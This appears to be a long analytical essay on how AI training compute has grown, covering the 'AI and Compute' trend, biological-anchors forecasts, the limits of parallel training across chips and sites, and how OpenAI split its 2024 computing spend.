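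Carey also calculated which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. One was enough computing to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood, which takes about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 10^18 operations per second, the middle of the published estimates. The trend would have reached this by early 2022, but Grok 4 only came close in 2025, after twice as long. Using Moravec's much lower estimate of the brain's computing power, AlphaGo Zero had already passed the milestone in 2017.

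In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that the data were, if anything, a reason to expect slower progress. If the AI improvements people had already seen took far more computing than they realized, then each doubling of computing had achieved less than they thought, and progress that required such fast growth in computing would soon have to stop. He pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, people see fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. He also noted that OpenAI's numbers covered only the best-funded projects. How much this matters depends on the answer to Hanson's question about the median machine and the largest.

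A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, accepted that algorithms were probably less efficient than people had believed. But it argued that nobody could measure the capability of AI systems precisely, so AI might also be further along than it looked, and that the largest runs might match a human brain's computing before the money ran out. Garfinkel was right that the pace could not last. His expectation of an underwhelming result has been less accurate, since even the slower growth that followed was enough to get from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 in five and a half years.

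### The end of the 3.4-month trend

The trend stopped holding at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the record for computing used in a training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, used only about 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. By 2021, a run on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much as GPT-3 and would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

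The case was less clear for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft. DeepMind had written that it trained each agent for 14 days on 16 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. An earlier calculation multiplied this by 600 agents and got 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov thought the agents had trained one after another. He calculated 2 × 10^23 FLOP from a later paper, which gave 12 types of agent, 44 days and 32 TPUs. A commenter then reduced this to 6 × 10^22 because Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several. The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, and the people involved disagreed mainly about which units of hardware to multiply.

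Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also titled *AI and Compute* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated the cost of staying on the trend, starting from Google's cloud price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. When GPT-3 came out, a training run on the trend would have taken 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 had taken only about 3,600. By the end of 2021, a run on the trend would have taken a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. In May 2023 the cost would pass the $13 billion spent finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass the GDP of the United States.

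Cheaper chips would have done little to slow the rise in the cost of training runs. If the price of computing halved every four years, the cost would pass US GDP five months later than at constant prices, and if it halved every two years, eleven months later. When the computing used in training runs doubles every 3.4 months, each halving of the price offsets only 3.4 months of growth.

CSET also compared the trend with the world's supply of chips. It estimated that 35 million AI chips entered data centers each year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, a single training run that followed the trend would have needed all of them for their entire working lives. The estimate of annual supply was far too high, since the five largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips in total by the end of 2025. But the trend rose so fast that even a tenfold error in the supply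 would move the date by only a year.

Lohn and Musser were right that developers could not afford to keep doubling their training runs every 3.4 months, but they went too far in expecting future progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computing. They estimated that a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and would cost about $200 million. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had trained with about half that much computing. Developers could still afford to double their runs every six months.

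### Four to five times a year

With 123 systems instead of OpenAI's original 15, Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing used in training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also thought that earlier analysts had mixed two groups of systems. Most systems followed one trend, but from late 2015 large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much computing. The amount used for these large models doubled only about every ten months. A single trend line through both groups is too steep if the data end soon after the large models appear, as OpenAI's did, and too flat if the data begin around then, as Lyzhov's did. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the division, because they first picked the large models by eye and based the estimate on only 16 of them.

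Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2024 with three times as many estimates. It found that the computing used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For the ten largest models at any time, the rate was 5.3-fold a year, but it slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers, and including them lowers it to 3.3-fold. AlphaGo Zero was also the endpoint of OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase.

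Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, most experiments were small compared with existing hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which somebody first had to buy and build. If this is right, the 3.4-month trend was partly a one-time catch-up, as training runs grew to match the size of the available clusters.

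The table starts from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and came out in May 2020, and applies different growth rates up to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI made the two middle projections, and the other two use the same starting point.

| Assumed growth | Largest run in March 2023 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years, like chips | 8 × 10^23 | 25 times too small |
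| Fourfold a year | 1 × 10^25 | half |
| Fivefold a year | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too large |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10^26 | 14 times too large |

The middle rows are accurate partly because Epoch AI chose the rates after seeing GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 would have suggested growth of anywhere from threefold to sevenfold a year, which gives a range from about 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25. That range is wide, but it contains the actual figure, while a forecast based on chips alone falls far from it. The rate has also held up since, with the largest known run growing about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

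Training compute that grows 4.1-fold a year doubles about twice a year. Chips that double in speed every two years supply half a doubling a year, or about a quarter of the total. The rest has to come from more chips, longer runs and better utilization.

### Biological anchors

A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by predicting chip prices and spending separately. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world economy, might arrive. For each future year she estimated the largest affordable run:

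largest training run (FLOP) = spending on the run ($) × computing per dollar (FLOP/$)

She compared this with her estimate of the computing needed to train such an AI. She based the estimate on several "biological anchors", including the computing done by a human brain and by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement over time. The model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2050, and she took 2050 as her median date.

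*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's main inputs. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of GDP, and the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. The computing used in the largest run would therefore double every 15 months. Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the computing required every 2 to 3.5 years.

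Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending in 2025 were, if anything, too high. In 2022 she revised her estimate of how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as Grok 4. By then, though, she had come to think a run that expensive was less likely by 2025.

Hadshar compared these inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Many had applied a modest multiplier to the current cost. By 2023, Epoch AI's data showed that a run had already cost more than $35 million. For later years, the superforecasters' predictions implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years.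 Using their numbers in Cotra's model moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending was the largest single reason.

By early 2026 even Cotra's forecast of 2050 looked too late to most people in the field, and she had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced the error using figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. He graded Cotra together with Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. They expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, though they ignored that training runs were also getting longer. But they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%.

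Algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings, and the amount of computing accounts for the rest. The largest training run was a reasonable unit for the hardware part of the forecast. Using another unit, such as the world's stock of chips, would not have corrected the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of how much computing it takes to match AlexNet. By 2019 a newer program needed 44 times less than the original, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal that nobody has reached. Alexander thinks the adjustment should have gone the other way, because matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found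 most of the improvements, while there was still much to gain at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months, at least twice as fast as even Cotra's unadjusted figure.

When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. Faster growth in computing and algorithms explains about half of this change. The other half comes from a higher estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate, which is much harder to check.

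Critics had found other weaknesses in the original model. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that it mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since any amount of computing eventually becomes affordable if chips keep getting cheaper. Alexander replies that chip prices turned out not to be the problem, but he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing how little support there was for the estimate of algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander doesn't think such a method has appeared, though he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050.

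Cotra's estimate of the computing required may have been wrong from the start. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, and asks whether everyone had missed it. Cotra assumed that AI designs in 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by analogy with other technologies, such as dialysis machines compared with kidneys and solar panels compared with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But at Cotra's own rate of progress, 20 years of better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

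## When do many chips work as one computer?

Training runs grew faster than chips improved because developers used more chips for each run. This helps only if the job can be divided among the chips. A thousand chips can do a thousand times as much arithmetic per second as one, but they finish a thousand times sooner only if none of them waits for another.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that the part of a job that nobody can divide limits the speed of the whole. Suppose n machines can split a share p of the work evenly, and one machine has to do the rest alone. Then:

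speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If 95% of a job can be split among machines and the rest must run on one, 1,000 machines of 1 megaFLOP/s (a million operations per second) do the job 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6, times as fast as one of them would. Together they work at about 20 megaFLOP/s, although their speeds add up to 1,000. A single machine of 100 megaFLOP/s would finish in about a fifth of the time. Adding more of the small machines would hardly help, since even a million of them would not exceed 20 megaFLOP/s.

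Some AI clusters now have about 100,000 chips. Under Amdahl's law, they can deliver half their combined speed only if no more than about a hundred-thousandth of the work must be done by one chip alone. Large training runs get fairly close to this, partly because developers use extra chips to train larger models on more data, which gives every chip more to do, rather than to finish the same job sooner. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories argued in 1988 that the parallel part of a job usually grows with the machine, while the serial part stays about the same.

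Amdahl's formula is still too generous, because it assumes that the machines never have to send each other anything.

### The Connection Machine

Moravec described in his exchange with Hanson how much communication between processors had mattered when he tried the Connection Machine. During a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer, he tried to move one of his robot programs onto a CM-2 with 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. The program turned a robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings. It had to line up two grids of data repeatedly, each time in a different position, and the processors spent most of their time waiting for data from elsewhere in the machine. Moravec tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or 10,000 instructions per second from each processor, compared with 20 MIPS from the Sparc-2 workstation on his desk.

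The CM-2 was very good at other jobs, such as finite-element calculations, which divide an object into small cells that mostly affect their neighbors. The same hardware could therefore perform like a supercomputer on an engineer's problem but only like two workstations on a roboticist's. Moravec also ran learning programs on a few dozen ordinary workstations for weeks over the holidays, which presumably worked because the programs seldom needed to exchange data. He could not routinely use them to control a robot because their owners complained that their computers had slowed down.

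### How chips share one model

Training a large model falls between these extremes. The software runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. The software then adjusts the parameters and starts on the next batch. These steps, one for each batch, have to run in order because each starts with the parameters the last one produced. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* distinguishes four ways to divide the work within a step.

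Data parallelism splits the batch among groups of chips. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, and the groups then combine their gradients before updating the parameters. They do this only once per step, but it moves a lot of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), that is 1.6 terabytes per step in 16-bit numbers.

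Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers, its successive stages of calculation, among chips. Each chip runs its own layers and passes the results to the next chip. If the whole batch went through at once, only one chip would work at a time, so developers split the batch into small portions and send them through one after another.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices, or tables of parameters, across chips. Each chip then has only part of a result, so the chips must combine their results after every one or two multiplications, which can mean hundreds of exchanges in a single step. Developers use this method only over the fastest connections. The fourth method, expert parallelism, is for models that send each token to a few specialized parts, or "experts", in each layer. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens must travel to the right chip and back at every layer.

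Developers usually combine several ways of splitting the work. The number of chips is the product of the splits, while the amount of communication grows with each split separately, so several moderate splits move less data than one extreme split. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, used 4,096 GPUs, arranged as 64 copies of the model, each with eight pipeline stages of eight chips.

### From the memory to the next site

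Where each split is used depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. The table gives the bandwidth available to one chip at increasing distances. The first two rows are for an H100 and use figures from SemiAnalysis and from GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. The last two are for chips in NVL72 racks and are derived from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which includes a design for a network between 23 sites.

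| Connection | Gigabytes per second for each chip | Suitable way to divide a model |
|---|---|---|
| To its own memory | 3,350 | none needed |
| To other chips in the same server | 450 in each direction | matrices, experts |
| To other racks in the building | 50 in each direction | layers, data |
| To the next site, in the 23-site design | about 7 in each direction | data |

The last figure is for the smallest site in the design, where about 110,000 chips would share the link.

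Distance also adds latency, the delay before the first data arrive. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber, so a round trip between sites 100 kilometers apart takes at least a millisecond. A developer can add bandwidth by laying more fiber, but can shorten this delay only by moving the sites closer together.

### How large can one training run be?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried to find the point at which moving data would take longer than doing arithmetic. An experiment would have needed millions of GPUs, so they built a simulator to find the best combination of the four methods. In their main scenario, a run lasts three months and uses H100-class chips with existing networks. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio, which DeepMind researchers had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Batch size grows with the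 cube root of the number of parameters.

Under these assumptions, utilization starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI's summary of the same work gives 2 × 10^28. Utilization falls because each chip's share of a matrix shrinks as developers add chips. When a chip multiplies two square matrices, the amount of arithmetic grows with the cube of their width, but the amount of data it reads grows only with the square. Halving the width therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the reading only to a quarter, and at some point the chip spends most of its time reading. A chip with faster arithmetic reaches this point sooner. In the simulations, the largest efficient run was smaller with H100s than with the older A100s, because Nvidia had improved the H100's arithmetic more than its memory and connections.

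Beyond this point a developer can still train larger models by paying for idle chips. Spending more cannot overcome the model's other limit, a "latency wall" at about 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI's example is a neural network with 400 trillion parameters. Training it on twenty tokens per parameter takes 8 × 10^15 tokens, or two billion steps at 4 million tokens per batch. To finish in three months, each step can last only about 4 milliseconds. If the network has 120 layers with two matrix multiplications each, and each step goes through them once forward and once backward, the chips have to exchange results 480 times in a row. At 9 microseconds per exchange, this alone takes about 4 milliseconds. Adding chips would not shorten this time, because the exchanges are the serial part of the job in Amdahl's sense.

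Developers can move both limits most easily by using larger batches, since the run then needs fewer steps. Beyond a "critical" batch size, however, extra text in each batch improves the model very little. A few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that the critical size grows faster than the simulator assumed. With their estimate, utilization starts to fall at 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Models with fewer layers would also help, but there is little published research on how much worse they would be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections to add no more than a factor of 100. Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property. Extending the run also helps. By the formula behind the worked example, doubling the time allows twice as many parameters. A model with twice as many parameters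 also trains on twice as many tokens, so a six-month run could use four times as much computing before reaching the wall.

A change in one uncertain assumption, the batch size, therefore moves the first limit 150-fold. No known training run has come close enough to the limit to test it. In 2024 Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years, but Grok 4 used only a fortieth of that.

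### Is a rack one machine or 72 chips?

Manufacturers have responded by linking more chips with the fastest connections. Eight chips can exchange data at full speed in Nvidia's usual H100 server, compared with 72 in an NVL72 rack. Developers using the rack can therefore split matrices and experts among nine times as many chips before they have to use the slower network. Huawei's systems link hundreds of its weaker chips in the same way.

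A rack like this still counts as one machine, but it does the work of a small cluster from 2023. Counting machines would equate it with one eight-chip server, and counting chips would equate it with nine of those servers with newer chips, so neither method accounts for the rack's faster connections.

Even the number of chips in a rack depends on what the manufacturer calls a chip. The GPUs in the first NVL72 racks each consist of two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package, and Nvidia counted each package as one GPU. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this a mistake and announced that Nvidia would count dies in the next generation, so the new rack became the Vera Rubin NVL144, though it would still have 72 packages. Nvidia later reversed the decision, and *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), its announcement of test results for the new rack, uses the name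 Vera Rubin NVL72. Anyone who relied on the 2025 name would have thought the number of GPUs per rack had doubled between generations, when the number of packages had not changed. H100-equivalents avoid this error because they measure a package's speed.

### An index that includes memory and connections

H100-equivalents rate a chip the same whether it shares a fast connection with seven others or with 71. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) corrects this with Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which holds the workload fixed and estimates how much of it each type of chip can handle.

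According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agentic work, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The two measures can therefore rank the same fleets differently. Counted by 8-bit speed, a company with 100,000 H100s has twice as many H100-equivalents as a company with 20,000 GB300s, but by the index the second company has about five times the inference capacity of the first.

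Part of the difference comes from the rack. Nvidia sells the same silicon in two forms, the GB300 NVL72 with groups of 72 chips and the B300 HGX with groups of eight. The index gives each chip in the larger group about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group. A chip is worth about 13 H100s in a group of eight and 25 in a group of 72.

Measurements support a gap of this size. AA-AgentPerf tests how many AI agents a system can serve at a required speed. In Nvidia's own results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a factor of 41. That factor applies to one model at one required speed, and Nvidia had a strong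 incentive to choose conditions that suited its new product.

A system's total output depends heavily on the speed required, because it can handle more requests at once if it answers each more slowly. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 by MLCommons, an industry group. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the total was 61 times higher, at 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, a fifth as many as before, and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token.

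Software can also change the order. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimization system, Maxwell, rewrote the software for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s and beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. The rewritten software's peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used program for the same purpose. The same kind of work could presumably speed up the GB300 too, so the B200's lead is probably temporary. But the threefold gain from software is larger than the 1.9-fold gain from the bigger rack, so the index is best for comparing hardware at one moment with equally good software.

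### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Developers have a strong reason to try to spread a training run across several sites, because utilities can seldom supply several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if it used spare capacity at existing power plants. Its design links 23 sites in the eastern United States with a ring of fiber 4,800 kilometers long. Each site is next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 NVL72 racks. In about 100 days at 30% utilization, they could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

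The sites would split only the data. Epoch AI imagines training a model of 72 trillion parameters with a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which it extrapolates from recent research. The run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. If the sites spend no more than 250 milliseconds per step exchanging gradients, the run takes at most 5% longer than it would at one site.

- A signal needs about 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.
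- Sending the gradients takes about 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. Sending the same gradients over a 10-gigabit business internet connection would take 32 hours per step.

The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for the fiber and its installation and $120 million is for switches. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks $150 billion, so even if the true cost of the network were ten times this estimate, it would add less than 2% to the cost of the project.

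The design's total of 5 × 10^28 FLOP is above the point where utilization falls in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main scenario. The two results are compatible because the design assumes a batch hundreds of times larger than the 4 million tokens in the latency example. It also assumes that developers have already solved how to coordinate the chips within each site. The design is therefore good evidence that long distances need not prevent a very large run, but it doesn't show that millions of chips can work on one efficiently. The batch size is the weakest assumption, since the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, one of the few leading models with published details, was 63 million tokens.

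Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest sites they can get power for, and to spread a training run over many sites mainly when it needs more than 10 gigawatts. Long links between sites can fail, the software is harder to work on, and permits for fiber across several states take time. A single large site can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication.

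### Training across sites in practice

By 2025 developers had begun training across data centers, over shorter distances and with smaller models. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings by dividing the data. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft planned a wide-area network that would let its data centers in different regions train models together.

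In 2026 smaller customers could buy a similar arrangement. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that connects two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to the customer as one cluster. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026) gives the link's bandwidth as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds, close to the minimum that the speed of light in fiber allows. If that bandwidth is available in each direction, the sites could exchange the gradients of a model the size of Llama 3.1 in about 50 milliseconds, fast enough to train it as one cluster. For Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model, the exchange would take more than eight seconds, longer than the sites would need to process the batch, so they would not work as one cluster.

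Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions.

Instead of using a faster link, sites can communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) explains that sites can train for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which reduces communication accordingly. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies the lower quality of the combined result as the tradeoff for communicating less.

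Researchers tested a later version, Decoupled DiLoCo, by training a model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronized training, and that the model did as well on standard language benchmarks as one trained in a single data center. But the model had 12 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1, so the test is weak evidence about whether the method would work for a leading model.

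Developers may not need to solve this problem for all of their training. In a growing part of it, a model generates text or attempts tasks and then learns from the results. Different sites can generate this text independently, much as Moravec's workstations worked independently over the holidays, and send back only the text.

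## Does the largest training run still show where AI stands?

Forecasters adopted the training run as their unit because they expected a larger run to produce a better model, and for several years it did. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each numbered GPT before GPT-5 took roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before. Since 2024, the largest run has been a poor guide to which model is best, partly because developers now use most of their computing power for other things.

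### Where OpenAI's computing went in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing went to final training runs, the jobs that directly produced released models. It used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so the $1 billion would be half of the $2 billion spent on research in 2024. Because it doesn't know how OpenAI separates research from training, it combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

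The largest final run in the period was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the middle of these ranges, about 63,000 chips running for 122 days would cost $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. The table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, with 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour for the smaller models.

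| Use of OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 67% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | about $390 million | 6% |
| Final runs of all other released models | about $50 million | 1% |

The investor documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the main finding doesn't depend on precise numbers, because the final training runs would account for only about a third of R&D spending even with every input at the top of its range.

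Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing when they prepared to sell shares in early 2026. They publish most of their models, so Epoch AI could estimate the computing used in their final training runs, which was again a minority of the R&D total. The rest of a developer's R&D computing goes to testing methods at smaller scale, generating artificial training data and basic research. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, but the training figure doesn't separate final runs from other training.

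### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

At 40% utilization, 63,000 H100s running for 122 days perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times as many as GPT-4 needed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI believes its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. The usual hundredfold increase between generations would have implied about 10^27 FLOP or more. The table extends the slower trend of four- to fivefold growth a year from GPT-4.

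| Model | Release | Size on trend (FLOP) | Estimated size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3 to 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 to 8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 to 10 × 10^26 | less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 | by September 2026 | 26 to 56 × 10^26 | 8 to 16 × 10^26 |

The trend predicted the size of the record run in 2025 fairly well, but not who would have the best model. Grok 4 came from the largest known run, yet according to Transformer, observers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Its developer, xAI, also had the least computing power of the five companies that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, equivalent to 615,000 H100s. GPT-4.5 had already been a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

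One reason for GPT-5's smaller run was that OpenAI couldn't spare the chips. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years requires ten times as many chips each year if the largest run always takes the same share of them. OpenAI's fleet was growing fourfold a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years.

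The other reason was that OpenAI had found it could scale up post-training, which took less additional computing than scaling up pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, and all training after that is post-training. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models, from o1-preview to o3, added only 1% to 30% to the computing used for their base models. If post-training takes 1% of a run's computing, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, while increasing pretraining tenfold makes the total almost ten times as large.

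This advantage disappears once post-training uses about as much computing as pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computing than GPT-4.5, and it very probably did. Epoch AI also thinks that developing GPT-5 took more computing than developing GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D spending on computing was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at final training runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

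### Computing outside the pretraining run

Most of the new post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI applied this training to a few base models and released the results under many names. A new name therefore doesn't imply a new pretraining run. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the attempts. This is inference, so it can use chips anywhere in the fleet.

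The finished model then uses more computing for each answer, because it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. The earlier model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If it gave 100 million answers a day at 500 tokens each, inference would take about five years to use as much computing as a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50,000 tokens each, it would take 19 days. A developer with a small fleet can still own such a model, but must limit its reasoning or serve fewer people.

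Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. This may be because WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which leaves little room for the skills that recent reinforcement learning has taught.

The size of the fleet doesn't explain the timing, however. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* tracks each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, although OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both years. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Others attribute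 Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code, but those agents would not explain why OpenAI sped up in 2024, when they were much weaker.

### From the biggest site to the biggest model

Since companies seldom announce the size of a run, some forecasters infer it from the size of the largest site. In December 2024 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, forecast that sites drawing one gigawatt would produce models trained with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. He started from models trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP on some 30,000 H100s. Clusters three times as large already existed. The new sites would have five times as many chips as those clusters, each chip would be 2.5 times as fast, and developers would train for 1.5 times as long. Together these factors make the run 56 times as large.

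The same method had worked for the previous generation. Nesov calculated that 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in four months, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 is two thirds of that. The match between site and model was still only approximate. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI's staff, records that the company used several clusters because no single one was large enough.

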